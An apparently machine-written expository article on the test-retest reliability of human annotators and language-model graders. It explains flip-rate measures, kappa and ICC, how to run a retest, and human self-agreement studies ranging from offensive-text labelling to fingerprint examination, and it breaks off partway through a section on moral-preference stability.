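# Test-Retest Reliability of Human Raters and Language-Model Graders

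## What does it mean for a rater to disagree with themselves, and how is it measured?

Test-retest reliability is how closely one rater's verdicts match when the rater judges the same cases again. A verdict can be a label ("hateful"), a choice ("patient B first") or a score ("seven out of ten"). Researchers in fields including physiotherapy and wine judging report this measure for people, usually as intra-rater reliability or self-consistency. Since 2023, the question of reliability has also come up for language models, because developers now use these models in place of human annotators to compare chatbot answers and to score the answers against written standards. A model grader, often called an LLM judge in papers, is a language model that receives a case with a question or standard and returns a verdict.

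Suppose a moderator is checking whether a comment under a news story breaks a rule against hateful content. The comment reads "These people ruin every town they move to", and the story is about a dispute over holiday homes in a district with many recent immigrants. She marks it hateful. Two weeks later the comment appears again among hundreds of others in her queue. She does not recognise it and marks it acceptable. An engineer then sends the comment and the rule to a model grader in two separate, identical calls, and it returns "hateful" once and "acceptable" once. A pass is one complete judgement of a case by one rater. The moderator and the model have each made two passes, and each gave a different verdict the second time.

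A model's verdict can vary because the model writes its answer one word at a time, drawing each word at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Unlikely words come up more often at high temperatures, while near zero the model almost always picks the most likely word.

The four verdicts don't show whether the moderator and the model would usually agree with each other, or which verdict was right. Inter-rater agreement is how closely different raters' verdicts match on the same cases. Validity is whether the verdicts are right, or measure what they are meant to measure. A rater can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the model grader Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same answers three times and gave 94% of them an identical score every time, yet its agreement with a second model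 grader fell just short of the customary minimum. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the standard example of consistency without validity, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. A grader that always prefers whichever answer comes first has the same problem, since its verdicts repeat perfectly but mean little. The chapter adds that a thermometer whose readings fluctuate randomly cannot be accurate in any useful sense. That is fair for a single reading but too strong for an average of many, because errors that scatter evenly around the truth cancel out.

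The terminology is inconsistent. Klaus Krippendorff, whose textbook on content analysis supplies much of it, distinguished stability (one annotator over time), reproducibility (across annotators) and accuracy (against a given standard), as Amidei recounts in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020). In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) also use "stability" for agreement within one person, but they use "reliability" for agreement between people, which is nearly the reverse of how a psychologist would understand the word.

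Abercrombie and colleagues also proposed interpreting annotators' agreement with each other alongside their agreement with themselves. Annotators who contradict each other but repeat their own labels probably hold different views, while if they also contradict themselves, the text is probably ambiguous or they were not paying attention. The first test of this idea did not support it, though the idea is plausible. Two researchers sorted the test items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, and their sorting did not explain how often annotators had agreed with each other or with themselves (p = 0.26). The test was weak, however, because the two researchers barely agreed on the sorting for some of the tasks.

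### Two meanings of "flip rate"

The simplest model of a yes-or-no rater assigns each case a number p, the probability that the rater says "yes" to that case on any one pass. If the question is whether a comment is offensive, p is close to 1 for a comment full of slurs and close to 0 for a birthday greeting. A case's margin is its distance from the point at which that rater's verdict would change, and p moves towards 0.5 as the margin shrinks. The model assumes that p stays the same between passes and that no pass influences the next. Separate calls to an unchanged language model nearly meet these conditions. If people remember their earlier answers or change their minds, the simple model is only an approximation.

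Two measures of inconsistency follow from p. The minority share, min(p, 1 − p), is the fraction of verdicts over many passes that differ from the rater's modal (most frequent) verdict. Nowak (2025) calls this the self-consistency error in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*. Pairwise disagreement is the probability that two passes, drawn at random, give different verdicts. The verdicts can be "yes" then "no" or "no" then "yes", each with probability p(1 − p), so the total is 2p(1 − p).

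If a rater gives one of two possible verdicts on a case with probability p = 0.86, the minority share is 14% and pairwise disagreement is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. Papers call both quantities the flip rate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines it as one minus the share of the most common verdict, which is the minority share. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) defines it as the fraction of pairs of runs whose verdicts differ, which is pairwise disagreement. The two papers' flip rates are therefore not directly comparable.

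The table shows both measures for several values of p, along with the average minority share a researcher would see after only three or ten passes.

| Chance of the modal verdict | Minority share | Pairwise disagreement | Average minority share seen in 3 passes | Average minority share seen in 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.86 | 14% | 24% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 32% | 16% | 20% |
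| 0.70 | 30% | 42% | 21% | 29% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 48% | 24% | 35% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 38% |

The conversion between minority share and pairwise disagreement works for a single case but not for averages over many cases. A rater with p = 0.86 on every case has an average minority share of 14% and an average pairwise disagreement of 24%. For a rater who is perfectly consistent on 72% of cases and chooses between two answers with equal probability on the other 28%, both averages are 14%, because both measures equal 50% on each of the random cases. A published average of one measure therefore determines only a range for the other.

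Yagubyan had two OpenAI models each compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of runs departed from the most common verdict on a question, and Yagubyan concludes that roughly one in seven evaluations would change on a re-run. But one in seven is the chance that a run differs from the most common verdict. The chance that a re-run differs from the previous run is between 14% and about 24%. It is probably below the top of that range, because a few very unstable questions pulled up the mean, and the median question had a minority share of only 4% to 6%. The minority share reached 56% on one question, which was possible because the grader could also return "tie". With three possible verdicts, the share can be as high as 67%.

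Studies that retest people usually have two passes and tend to report the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same, which is 100% minus pairwise disagreement. When Abercrombie and colleagues asked 16 annotators twice whether certain texts were offensive, 74.4% of the verdicts matched, so pairwise disagreement was 25.6%. The average minority share could be anywhere from 15% to 26%. Comparing the 25.6% with Yagubyan's 13.6% doesn't show that people are twice as inconsistent as models.

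Some papers use "flip rate" for things other than retests. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, count the verdicts that a model changes after a user pushes back. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) applies the term to verdicts that change after a rewording or other transformation that should not matter. In both cases, the input changes. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) counts how often two large sets of samples on one question have different plurality winners, so a "flip" is a change in the outcome of a vote.

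### What a handful of passes can show

Raters look steadier than they are when they are observed over only a few passes, at least as measured by the minority share. If a rater decides a case by coin toss on each of three passes, eight sequences of verdicts are equally likely. Two of them (all "yes" and all "no") have no dissenting verdict, and the other six contain one dissenting verdict out of three. The average observed minority share is therefore 6/8 × 1/3, or 25%, although the rater's true minority share is 50%.

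The error runs in one direction because the researcher does not know the modal verdict in advance and takes it from the same few passes. If the rarer verdict happens to lead, it becomes the standard, and the passes that gave it are counted as agreement. Nowak proves that the estimate is biased downwards for any p strictly between 0 and 1, that the bias is worst at p = 1/2, and that with an even number n of passes it cannot exceed √(1/(2πn)). This limit is about 13 percentage points for ten passes and under 6 for fifty. In the table above, the estimates after three passes are 21% for a rater at 0.70 and 25% for a pure coin-tosser. The proof assumes independent passes, and Nowak notes that shared randomness or caching would change its constants.

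Pairwise disagreement does not have this problem. In the coin-toss example, six of the eight possible sequences have one pass that differs from the other two. Two of the three pairs in each of those sequences disagree, so the average is 6/8 × 2/3, or exactly 50%. The average is correct with two or more passes, although with only two the estimate for any single case is extremely rough because it can only be 0% or 100%. Pairwise disagreement is therefore the safer of the two measures for comparing a person's two passes with a model's ten or fifty.

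A third statistic, which Ayyagari calls the waver fraction, is the share of cases on which the verdict changed at least once. It needs even more caution because it rises with the number of passes. A case with p = 0.9 will show a change in 18% of two-pass retests and in 65% of ten-pass retests, so waver fractions are comparable only between studies with equal numbers of passes. The statistic is useful because it shows whether inconsistency is concentrated in a few cases or spread across many. In a pilot with 50 prompts and ten passes each, Ayyagari's grader wavered on 20% of the prompts, and on those its verdicts differed in 32% of pairs of passes. Multiplying the two gives the overall pairwise disagreement of 6.4%, which a grader that wavered mildly on every prompt could also produce.

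### Agreement beyond luck

Raw percentages have another weakness. A moderator who marks nearly everything acceptable will match her earlier verdicts most of the time even if she reads nothing. Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that the overall frequency of each verdict would produce by luck. For two passes with labels as verdicts, the usual choice is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

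A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than luck, and negative values mean worse than luck.

Imagine 100 cases, two passes, and the same verdict on 90 of them. If half of the verdicts on each pass are "yes", a rater who handed out labels at random in those proportions would match on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, of cases. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. If 90% of the verdicts are "no", random labelling would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. The counts show where the difference comes from:

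| Verdicts on each pass | "Yes" both times | Changed | "No" both times | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 yes, 50 no | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.80 |
| 10 yes, 90 no | 5 | 10 | 85 | 0.44 |
| 5 yes, 95 no | 0 | 10 | 90 | −0.05 |

With an even split, 45 of the 50 cases rated "yes" on the first pass were rated "yes" again. In the second row, only 5 of 10 were. In the third row, none were, yet raw agreement is still 90%.

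Statisticians call this pattern the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that it becomes noticeable once one verdict accounts for more than about 60% of cases, and reports that an alternative coefficient, AC1, stays close to the raw agreement. Whether that is an advantage depends on the use. If "yes" means "remove this as hate speech", a rater who repeats only half of their removals has a real problem, which kappa shows but AC1 and the raw percentage do not. But kappa also depends on the mix of cases, so kappas from data with different proportions of hateful comments are not directly comparable. The paradox also occurs with model graders. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models that labelled medical answers had high raw agreement but low kappas on one category, because nearly all the labels there were the same. Publishing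 the counts alongside the coefficient would settle most of these arguments.

Krippendorff's alpha can handle designs that kappa cannot. It works with any number of passes and with missing ratings, so it is the natural choice when annotators skip items or when some of a model's replies contain no readable verdict. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts, so on a five-point scale a change from 4 to 5 can count for much less than a change from 1 to 5. In a retest, one rater's passes replace the different raters in the standard formula.

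For numerical scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between cases. The rest comes from repetition. Like kappa, the ICC depends on which cases are scored. When Yagubyan had the two models score answers out of ten, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and the ICCs were 0.58 and 0.77. The answers were all good, averaging above 9, so they differed little from one another. If their quality had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same 0.6-point variation between repeats would have given an ICC of 0.92.

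The ICC also comes in ten forms, and Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, ask researchers to state which one they used, since the choice can change the result. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), a model grader scored 20 spacecraft-trajectory solutions five times each. From the same 100 scores, the ICC was 0.748 for a single pass and 0.937 for the average of five. The forms also differ in whether they measure consistency or absolute agreement. If a rater scores everything exactly one point lower two weeks later, a consistency ICC is still 1 because the order of the scores and the gaps between them are unchanged, but an absolute-agreement ICC drops. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both because a difference between them reveals a systematic shift.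 For test-retest studies in particular, Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, found no consensus on the right formula.

Authors often translate these coefficients into words such as "moderate" or "excellent", but these labels have little value. The customary threshold is 0.60 for kappa and 0.667 for alpha, so the moderator with 90% raw self-agreement passes or fails depending on how many hateful comments were in the sample. The most popular scale of adjectives for kappa comes from Landis and Koch, who described it as arbitrary, according to *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* (Quinn, Tryposkiadis and colleagues, 2023). That review of 79 studies found favourable conclusions based on kappas from −0.05 to 1.00 and ICCs from 0.14 to 0.99. For the ICC, papers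 report different cut-offs even when they cite the same guideline. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* says Koo and Li call 0.75 to 0.9 "good", while *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* says they call anything from 0.75 up "excellent". Yagubyan's 0.77 would be good by the first reading and excellent by the second, and Yagubyan's paper describes it as moderate to good.

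### Running a retest

To measure how consistent a human rater is, a researcher gives them a batch of cases, waits, and then presents some or all of the cases again, mixed with new ones so that the rater cannot tell which are repeats. The order should differ between sessions because a mild insult looks milder after ten vicious ones, and repeating the order would repeat that effect, making the rater seem more consistent than they are. The rater must not see their earlier verdicts. COSMIN, a checklist that medical researchers use to appraise such studies, includes that requirement and also calls for an appropriate interval and a case that has not changed in the meantime. Retests of written material are easier to interpret, and one reason is that a text, like a stored scan, stays the same between sessions, while a patient may recover.

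The interval between ratings is hard to choose. With a short one, raters may answer from memory and look more consistent than they are, while over a long one their standards may change. In a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that reported self-agreement. Fifteen of these did not give enough information to work out the interval, and most of the others repeated the items within one session. The longest intervals were a year. Two of the papers varied the interval deliberately, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and in both, inconsistency grew with the wait. A self-agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without its interval. Abercrombie and colleagues chose two weeks for their own experiment and lost participants as a result. Of the 30 annotators who began the first task, 16 completed both rounds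 of all four tasks, and these may well have been the more conscientious ones.

Amidei points out that raters in a second session also get tired, lose focus and let their standards slip, and proposes looking for contradictions within a single session instead. A rater who prefers sentence A to B, B to C, and C to A has given circular preferences without seeing any pair twice. This method works only for preferences, not labels or scores. Without a "tie" option, purely random answers avoid a circle 75% of the time, so it is hard to tell a careful rater from a careless one. A circle can also arise when the rater judges one pair on grammar and the next on fluency.

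A model grader can be retested within seconds. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes the design as presenting the same case many times under a fixed rubric and prompt. Each pass is a separate call, and nothing carries over unless someone includes the earlier verdict in the input, so there is no need to wait between passes. The researcher does have to keep everything else constant. Providers update models without changing their names, so the researcher has to check that the same version answered every call. In comparisons of two answers, their order also has to stay fixed, because swapping them changes the input. Shuffling the cases is harmless when each call contains only one. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers across the 50 passes, so those flip rates combine run-to-run variation with any preference for the answer that came first. Ayyagari always showed the reference answer first.

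Unreadable replies and caching can both distort the count. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of one grader's replies contained no readable verdict because the text ran on until it hit the length limit. Forcing the reply into a fixed format with a separate field for the verdict removed nearly all of these failures. With caching, a provider stores a reply and returns it when an identical request arrives, so the second pass is a copy of the first and agrees with it perfectly. A random string in each prompt would prevent this. Ayyagari did not include one and therefore treats the measured disagreement rates as lower bounds.

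## How often do annotators and professionals change their verdict on the same case?

Researchers who train or test models on human labels mostly treat an annotator's first label as settled. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers that report self-agreement, but these come from a narrow part of the field. More than half concern machine translation, usually with people rating the quality of translated text, and only one concerns abusive language. Authors who explained why they collected repeat labels usually wanted to check the quality of the work or the consistency of the annotators. None of them considered that a changed label might be informative in itself.

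The search dates from September 2022. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 80,000 papers have no use for human labels, so their share of under 0.07% exaggerates the neglect. But 56 papers is still very few for a field that depends so heavily on labelled data.

### The same texts two weeks later

For their own experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues recruited annotators on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They accepted only people in the United States whose first language was English and whose previous work on the site had a 100% approval rate. The annotators labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks and relabelled the same texts two weeks later.

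Two of the tasks call for social judgement: whether a text is offensive, and whether its sentiment is positive, negative or objective. The other two are about language. In the entailment task, annotators decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the anaphora task, they decide whether an expression refers to something, as "it" does in "I dropped the cup and it broke" but not in "it was raining".

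| Task | Possible labels | Same annotator, two weeks apart | Two different annotators | Self-agreement corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 49% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 54% |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% | 59% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 61% |
| All four | | 74.2% | 66.7% | |

Annotators changed about a quarter of their labels. Someone who guesses evenly among the labels will match their earlier answer half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. The last column roughly corrects for this, so that the two-label and three-label tasks are easier to compare, by showing how far self-agreement rose from the chance level towards 100%. Annotators were least consistent about sentiment on the raw percentages, but about offence after the correction. A proper correction would use the actual frequency of each label, so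 the change in order matters more than the exact values.

Annotators matched their own earlier labels only 7.5 percentage points more often than they matched another annotator's. Much of the apparent disagreement between annotators would therefore appear even if one person labelled everything twice. The gap was widest for entailment, at 14 points, compared with 4 to 6 for the other tasks. Stable personal differences in interpretation were therefore most visible in entailment, which researchers often treat as an objective task.

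Offence and anaphora had higher raw agreement than sentiment and entailment, both within and between annotators. After Abercrombie and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference in self-agreement was between sentiment and anaphora. They had instead predicted that annotators would stick to their own labels more on the two social tasks than on the linguistic ones, because they expected the social tasks to be more subjective.

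The one-in-four figure applies to difficult texts. The researchers deliberately picked items on which the original annotators had disagreed, 50 from each of four existing datasets. An ordinary moderation queue contains many birthday greetings and plain slurs, which people would label the same way every time. If a fifth of a moderator's queue were as hard as these texts and she repeated 98% of her verdicts on the rest, she would change about 7% of her verdicts overall. The experiment is good evidence that self-agreement on contested texts is far from perfect, but its result can't be used as an error rate for a whole dataset.

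The annotators differed little in consistency. The most consistent one repeated 81.5% of labels and the least consistent 67.5%, and the standard deviation across annotators was 4.3 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points over 200 texts, so the real differences between annotators were small. Self-agreement varied more between texts, with a standard deviation of 16.3 points, compared with about 11 expected by chance with 16 annotators. Removing the least consistent annotators would have achieved very little, because even the most consistent one changed almost a fifth of labels, and labels changed much more often on some texts than on others.

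The same labels score lower on kappa, averaging 0.23 for self-agreement and 0.04 for agreement between annotators. The paper calculates kappa for each text and then averages the results, so the kappa paradox lowers the score of any text that nearly everyone labels the same way. The 0.23 is better read as a sign that annotators repeated their own labels somewhat more often than the overall split on each text would predict.

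### Can anyone tell which texts will cause trouble?

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed classifying texts by both agreement between annotators and annotators' agreement with themselves. In their data, they classified 36.5% of texts as ambiguous or difficult, 14.5% as subjective and 40% as straightforward. The remaining 9% had high agreement between annotators but low self-agreement, which is hard to explain except by luck or systematic error.

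By this classification, 48% of the entailment texts and 46% of the sentiment texts were ambiguous or difficult, compared with 30% for offence and 22% for anaphora. The categories are based on the agreement figures, so they can't explain those figures. Each text's category is also uncertain, because it rests on two labels from each of only 16 people.

An independent judgement of ambiguity would be more useful. The two researchers' sorting was meant to provide one, but it did not predict annotators' agreement. The researchers' own agreement on which texts were subjective, ambiguous or straightforward varied widely by task, with a kappa of 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offence, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. They agreed on the anaphora texts about as often as expected by chance, even though annotators were most consistent on that task.

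The choice of texts also made it harder to find a relationship between perceived ambiguity and changed labels. Every text had already divided one group of annotators, so few can have been straightforward, and a test with more easy texts might find one. For now, the experiment does not support asking an expert to pick out the unstable cases by eye. Having the cases labeled a second time is a more direct way to find them.

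### Hate speech in a second language

People sometimes take different moral positions and react less strongly to offensive phrases in a second language, which psychologists call the foreign-language effect. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, tested whether this effect also changes how consistently annotators label hate speech, using English and German. They expected annotators to agree with themselves less when the language differed, but did not find this.

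Average self-agreement in that experiment was 74.5%, almost identical to the 74.4% for offence in the 2025 experiment. The two experiments used similar intervals and the same recruitment and annotation platforms. The match makes it less likely that either figure is a fluke, but it doesn't show that trained moderators would change as many verdicts, because both groups were paid volunteers working online and some of the inconsistency may come from inattention.

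### Professional judgement

Ashton (2000) reviewed research on the test-retest reliability of professionals' judgements, including only experiments in which the judgements were reasonably similar to those they made in their everyday work. The studies came mainly from medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources, and business. Some studies repeated cases within a single session, while others repeated the whole task a few days to several months later.

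Average reliability differed between the four areas and between the two kinds of retest. A single average for "professional judgement" would therefore be misleading, and a figure for doctors can't be compared with one for weather forecasters unless the study designs match. The studies also varied greatly in method and quality, and Ashton concluded that knowledge of this basic property of human judgement was "quite meager".

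Fingerprint examiners compare latent prints with exemplars. A latent print is the mark a finger leaves on an object, and it is often partial or smudged. An exemplar is a print taken deliberately from a known person. The examiner first decides whether the latent print is good enough to use. If it is, the examiner compares it with the exemplar and concludes that the same finger made both (an individualization), that different fingers did (an exclusion), or that the comparison is inconclusive.

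In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months. Each examiner again compared 25 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. They repeated 89.1% of their individualizations and 90.1% of their exclusions.

Most of the changed verdicts became inconclusive. Complete reversals were also rare when examiners judged whether a latent print was usable. Only 1% went from "no value even for exclusion" to good enough for an individualization, or the other way. The middle option affects the comparison with offensive texts, because an examiner who becomes slightly less sure can switch to "inconclusive", while an annotator who must choose between "offensive" and "not offensive" can change the verdict only by reversing it. The examiner's change may therefore look less serious even if their confidence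 shifted equally.

Ulery and colleagues found that examiners' repeat verdicts were highly consistent on some pairs of prints and very inconsistent on others. Most of the variation concerned whether there was enough information to reach a conclusion. They attribute much of it to having to make categorical decisions in borderline cases. The pattern was similar in the labelling experiment, where inconsistency depended more on the text than on the annotator.

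In the same study, examiners repeated none of their four false positives (matching prints from different fingers) and 30% of their false negatives (wrongly excluding the finger that made the print). Four cases are too few to show that false positives never recur. Even if examiners repeated half of such errors, they would repeat none out of four about 6% of the time.

Examiners repeated nine in ten of their exclusions overall but only three in ten of their wrong exclusions (false negatives). A second look by the same examiner would raise doubts about many of these errors. It would still miss the three in ten that the examiner repeated, which is a practical reason to bring in a different examiner as well.

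Expertise may well contribute to the gap between the examiners' 90% and the online annotators' 74%, but the tasks also differed. The annotators saw only texts that had already caused disagreement, and they could not call a case inconclusive. The examiners' longer interval doesn't explain their advantage, since seven months leaves more time than two weeks for forgetting and for changes of standard.

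### Tasks with firm rules

Self-agreement can be close to perfect when the rules are detailed and the material is repetitive. Pizzorno (2026), in *Correction as Annotation*, analysed the grammar of 160 inventories of goods that clerks and notaries in Marseille compiled between 1258 and 1446. The task was to identify each word's part of speech, the word it depends on (its head) and the relation between the two. Pizzorno followed Universal Dependencies, an international annotation scheme with a fixed set of categories, and added written rules for constructions that the scheme leaves open.

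The inventories repeat many set phrases. The most common kind of sentence, which consists of the word *item*, a number and a noun, accounts for 1,439 of the 6,903 sentences. Pizzorno therefore annotated some phrases again in batches weeks or months apart, with no record of earlier decisions to consult. The 64 repeated phrases gave 286 pairs of decisions about individual words. Pizzorno assigned the same part of speech in 99.3% of the pairs, the same head in 100% and the same relation in 99.65%. Agreement stayed above 99% when the comparison also included phrases that differed by one or two words.

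Only two phrases received different analyses. In one, *quoquina* ("kitchen") was once a noun and once an adverb, and in the other, *lapidis* ("of stone") was once adjectival and once nominal. Pizzorno describes both differences as analytic choices, not errors. The second is a little surprising, because the annotator wrote the project's rule on nouns that modify other nouns, which uses a mortar "of stone" as its example.

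These figures overstate how consistent a person would be on Latin grammar in general. Pizzorno calls them an upper bound, because repeated formulas are the easiest text to annotate consistently. The method of annotation probably raised them further. Pizzorno annotated by correcting the output of a language-analysis program, and by the later rounds was changing only 14% to 18% of its words. After each round, Pizzorno retrained the program on all the corrections made up to then. When a phrase came up again, the program could suggest the analysis Pizzorno had given it before, and accepting that suggestion would count as self-agreement.

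The type of rule may explain part of the difference between 99% for phrase annotation and 74% for offensive language. A rule such as "treat the listed object as the head of the phrase" leaves little to decide once the annotator has recognised the construction. To judge whether a sentence is offensive, the annotator has to imagine a speaker, a target and an audience, and may emphasise different things on a second reading. But the difference can't be attributed to the rules alone, because the material, the annotators and the help from software also differed, and no study here gives the same people both a strict and a loose rule for the same cases.

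Formal procedures also don't remove inconsistency if they depend on an earlier judgement. A software team can estimate the effort for a project with a formula instead of asking an experienced developer for a number of hours, but the formula may need someone to rate the project's complexity. A developer who rates the same project differently on Monday and Friday will then get two different estimates, even though the formula is consistent.

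### Repeated ratings on a five-point scale

When raters give scores, the size of a change matters as well as its frequency. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate how similar two chatbot answers to the same question were, from 1 (as different as possible) to 5 (nearly identical). The annotators rated overall similarity in the first round and, a day later, similarity of meaning and similarity of form, such as layout and sentence construction.

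In each round, every annotator met three of the pairs a second time, with at least 12 other items in between and the two answers in reverse order. That produced 24 repeated ratings for each kind of similarity:

| What the annotators rated | Identical score | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 (67%) | 0.33 points | 1 point |
| Form | 18 of 24 (75%) | 0.25 points | 1 point |
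| Meaning | 19 of 24 (79%) | 0.21 points | 1 point |

The percentages of identical scores are similar to those for offensive texts, but no rating moved by more than one point. A move from 3 to 4 has little effect on an average over many items, but if an engineer discards every pair that scores 4 or more, it determines whether the pair is kept.

Inattention probably doesn't explain most of the changes. Qiu and colleagues also included pairs of identical answers, which received the maximum score of 5 in 46 of 48 ratings and a 4 in the other two. The same people still changed their scores for a quarter or a third of the less obvious pairs.

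With only 24 repeats, the differences between the three rows mean little. For overall similarity, the true rate of identical scores could plausibly be from about 47% to 82%. The retest interval was also short. The paper calls the gap between repeats a substantial delay, but both rounds together took about an hour and contained more than 80 items, so twelve items would have taken roughly ten minutes.

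### How memory inflates self-agreement

After ten minutes, an annotator may recognise a pair of answers and remember having given it a 3. Repeating the 3 then takes no fresh judgement. Suppose a rater remembers and repeats a fraction m of their verdicts, and judges the other cases afresh with self-agreement a. The self-agreement a researcher will observe is:

observed self-agreement = m + (1 − m) × a

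If a rater remembers and repeats 40% of their verdicts, and fresh judgements on the rest match 74% of the time, the observed match rate is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.74, or 84%. By the same formula, if the annotators who repeated 79% of their meaning scores had remembered a third of all their scores, their fresh judgements would have matched 69% of the time.

The formula assumes that remembered cases are no easier to judge than the others. But people may well remember striking cases best, and they would have judged many of those the same way even without remembering them. If so, memory raises agreement less than the formula implies. Researchers seldom know m, so the formula is better for judging how large the problem could be than for correcting a published figure.

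The human studies differ enormously in how much opportunity they gave memory to work:

| Study | Raters | Repeated cases | Interval | Verdicts repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 8 annotators | 3 pairs of answers each, per round | At least 12 items | 67% to 79% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, four tasks | 16 online annotators | 200 texts each | Two weeks | 74.2% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, hate speech | Online annotators | Hate-speech texts | Similar to the four-task study | 74.5% |
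| Pizzorno | 1 expert | 64 repeated phrases | Weeks or months | 99.3% to 100% |
| Ulery and colleagues | 72 fingerprint examiners | 25 pairs of prints each | About seven months | 89.1% of individualizations, 90.1% of exclusions |

In this table, self-agreement doesn't fall steadily as the interval grows, because the tasks differ too much. To see the effect of time, researchers have to vary the interval within one task. In one study that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, annotators linked words in a sentence to the matching words in its translation, then repeated the task after a week, two weeks or a month. Their consistency was still falling after two weeks, so two weeks may be too short to show the long-run level of self-agreement.

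Waiting is the simplest way to keep raters from remembering their earlier verdicts, and the seven months between fingerprint tests make it unlikely that examiners recalled many of theirs. Studies with shorter gaps can put enough other material between repeats, as Qiu and colleagues did, or make the repeated case look different. Reversing the two answers suited their question about similarity, because A is as similar to B as B is to A. It would be riskier if annotators had to choose the better answer, since the order could then change the verdict.

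Translation disguises a text more thoroughly, but it may also change how offensive the text is. In the hate-speech experiment, the researchers expected annotators to agree with themselves less often when the language differed, but they did not see this drop. This is a small hint that annotators were not relying on memory of the exact wording to repeat their labels. They could still have remembered what a text was about and recalled their verdict from that.

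Every design needs to withhold the earlier verdicts, but the Latin project shows that this may not be enough. Pizzorno could not look up past decisions, but the retrained program could show them again as suggestions. A moderation team has the same problem if it shows annotators labels suggested by a model trained on their past work. To measure self-agreement properly, the team would have to hide the suggestions on the repeated cases.

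## When a person's verdict changes, is it noise or a changed mind?

The moderator who marked the comment about holiday homes as hateful, then marked it as acceptable two weeks later, may have been tired on one of those days. Or she may have thought more about the rule and decided the comment did not break it. Her self-agreement falls by the same amount either way, but a team training a model on her labels would want to ignore a change caused by tiredness and adopt one caused by reconsideration.

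Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the term occasion noise for the effect of passing circumstances such as mood, fatigue and attention. Practice can also change verdicts, in ways that are neither noise nor quite a changed mind. People who judge many similar cases may simplify the task and come to rely on one or two features. They may also still be learning what the categories mean. These causes leave different traces:

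| Cause | Does the new verdict last? | When do changes occur? | Do they share a direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing mood or attention | No | Between any two occasions | No |
| Simplification with practice | While the person keeps the shortcut | As cases accumulate | Towards the verdict that the main feature favours |
| Learning the scheme | Usually | Early on, or after instruction | Often, towards the scheme's definitions |
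| Reconsideration | Usually | After reflection, discussion or new information | Only if people met similar arguments |

### Who should get the kidney?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants could complete ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. In Study Two, the larger of the paper's two experiments, six pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to disguise the repeats.

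In this study, a person's stability on a pair is the share of times they gave their most common verdict. Among the 52 participants who answered at least half of the questions, stability averaged 99.0% to 99.6% on the three uncontroversial pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% on the three controversial ones. In the most evenly divided pair, one patient stood to gain 20 years of life, while the other stood to gain 10 but had an elderly dependent and had waited two years longer. Only five participants gave the same verdict every time on all six pairs.

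Carelessness does not explain much of this. Participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in under 2% of trials, so they rarely noticed a slip. They also weren't rushing when they departed from their usual verdict. On the pair just described, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest.

Participants changed their verdicts mainly on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, added the weights to give every patient a priority score, and compared the scores within each pair. On the controversial pairs, people were more consistent when the gap between the scores was larger (r = 0.43). The amount of information to compare mattered less. One uncontroversial pair differed on all five features, as the controversial pairs did, and participants still gave their most common verdict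 99% of the time.

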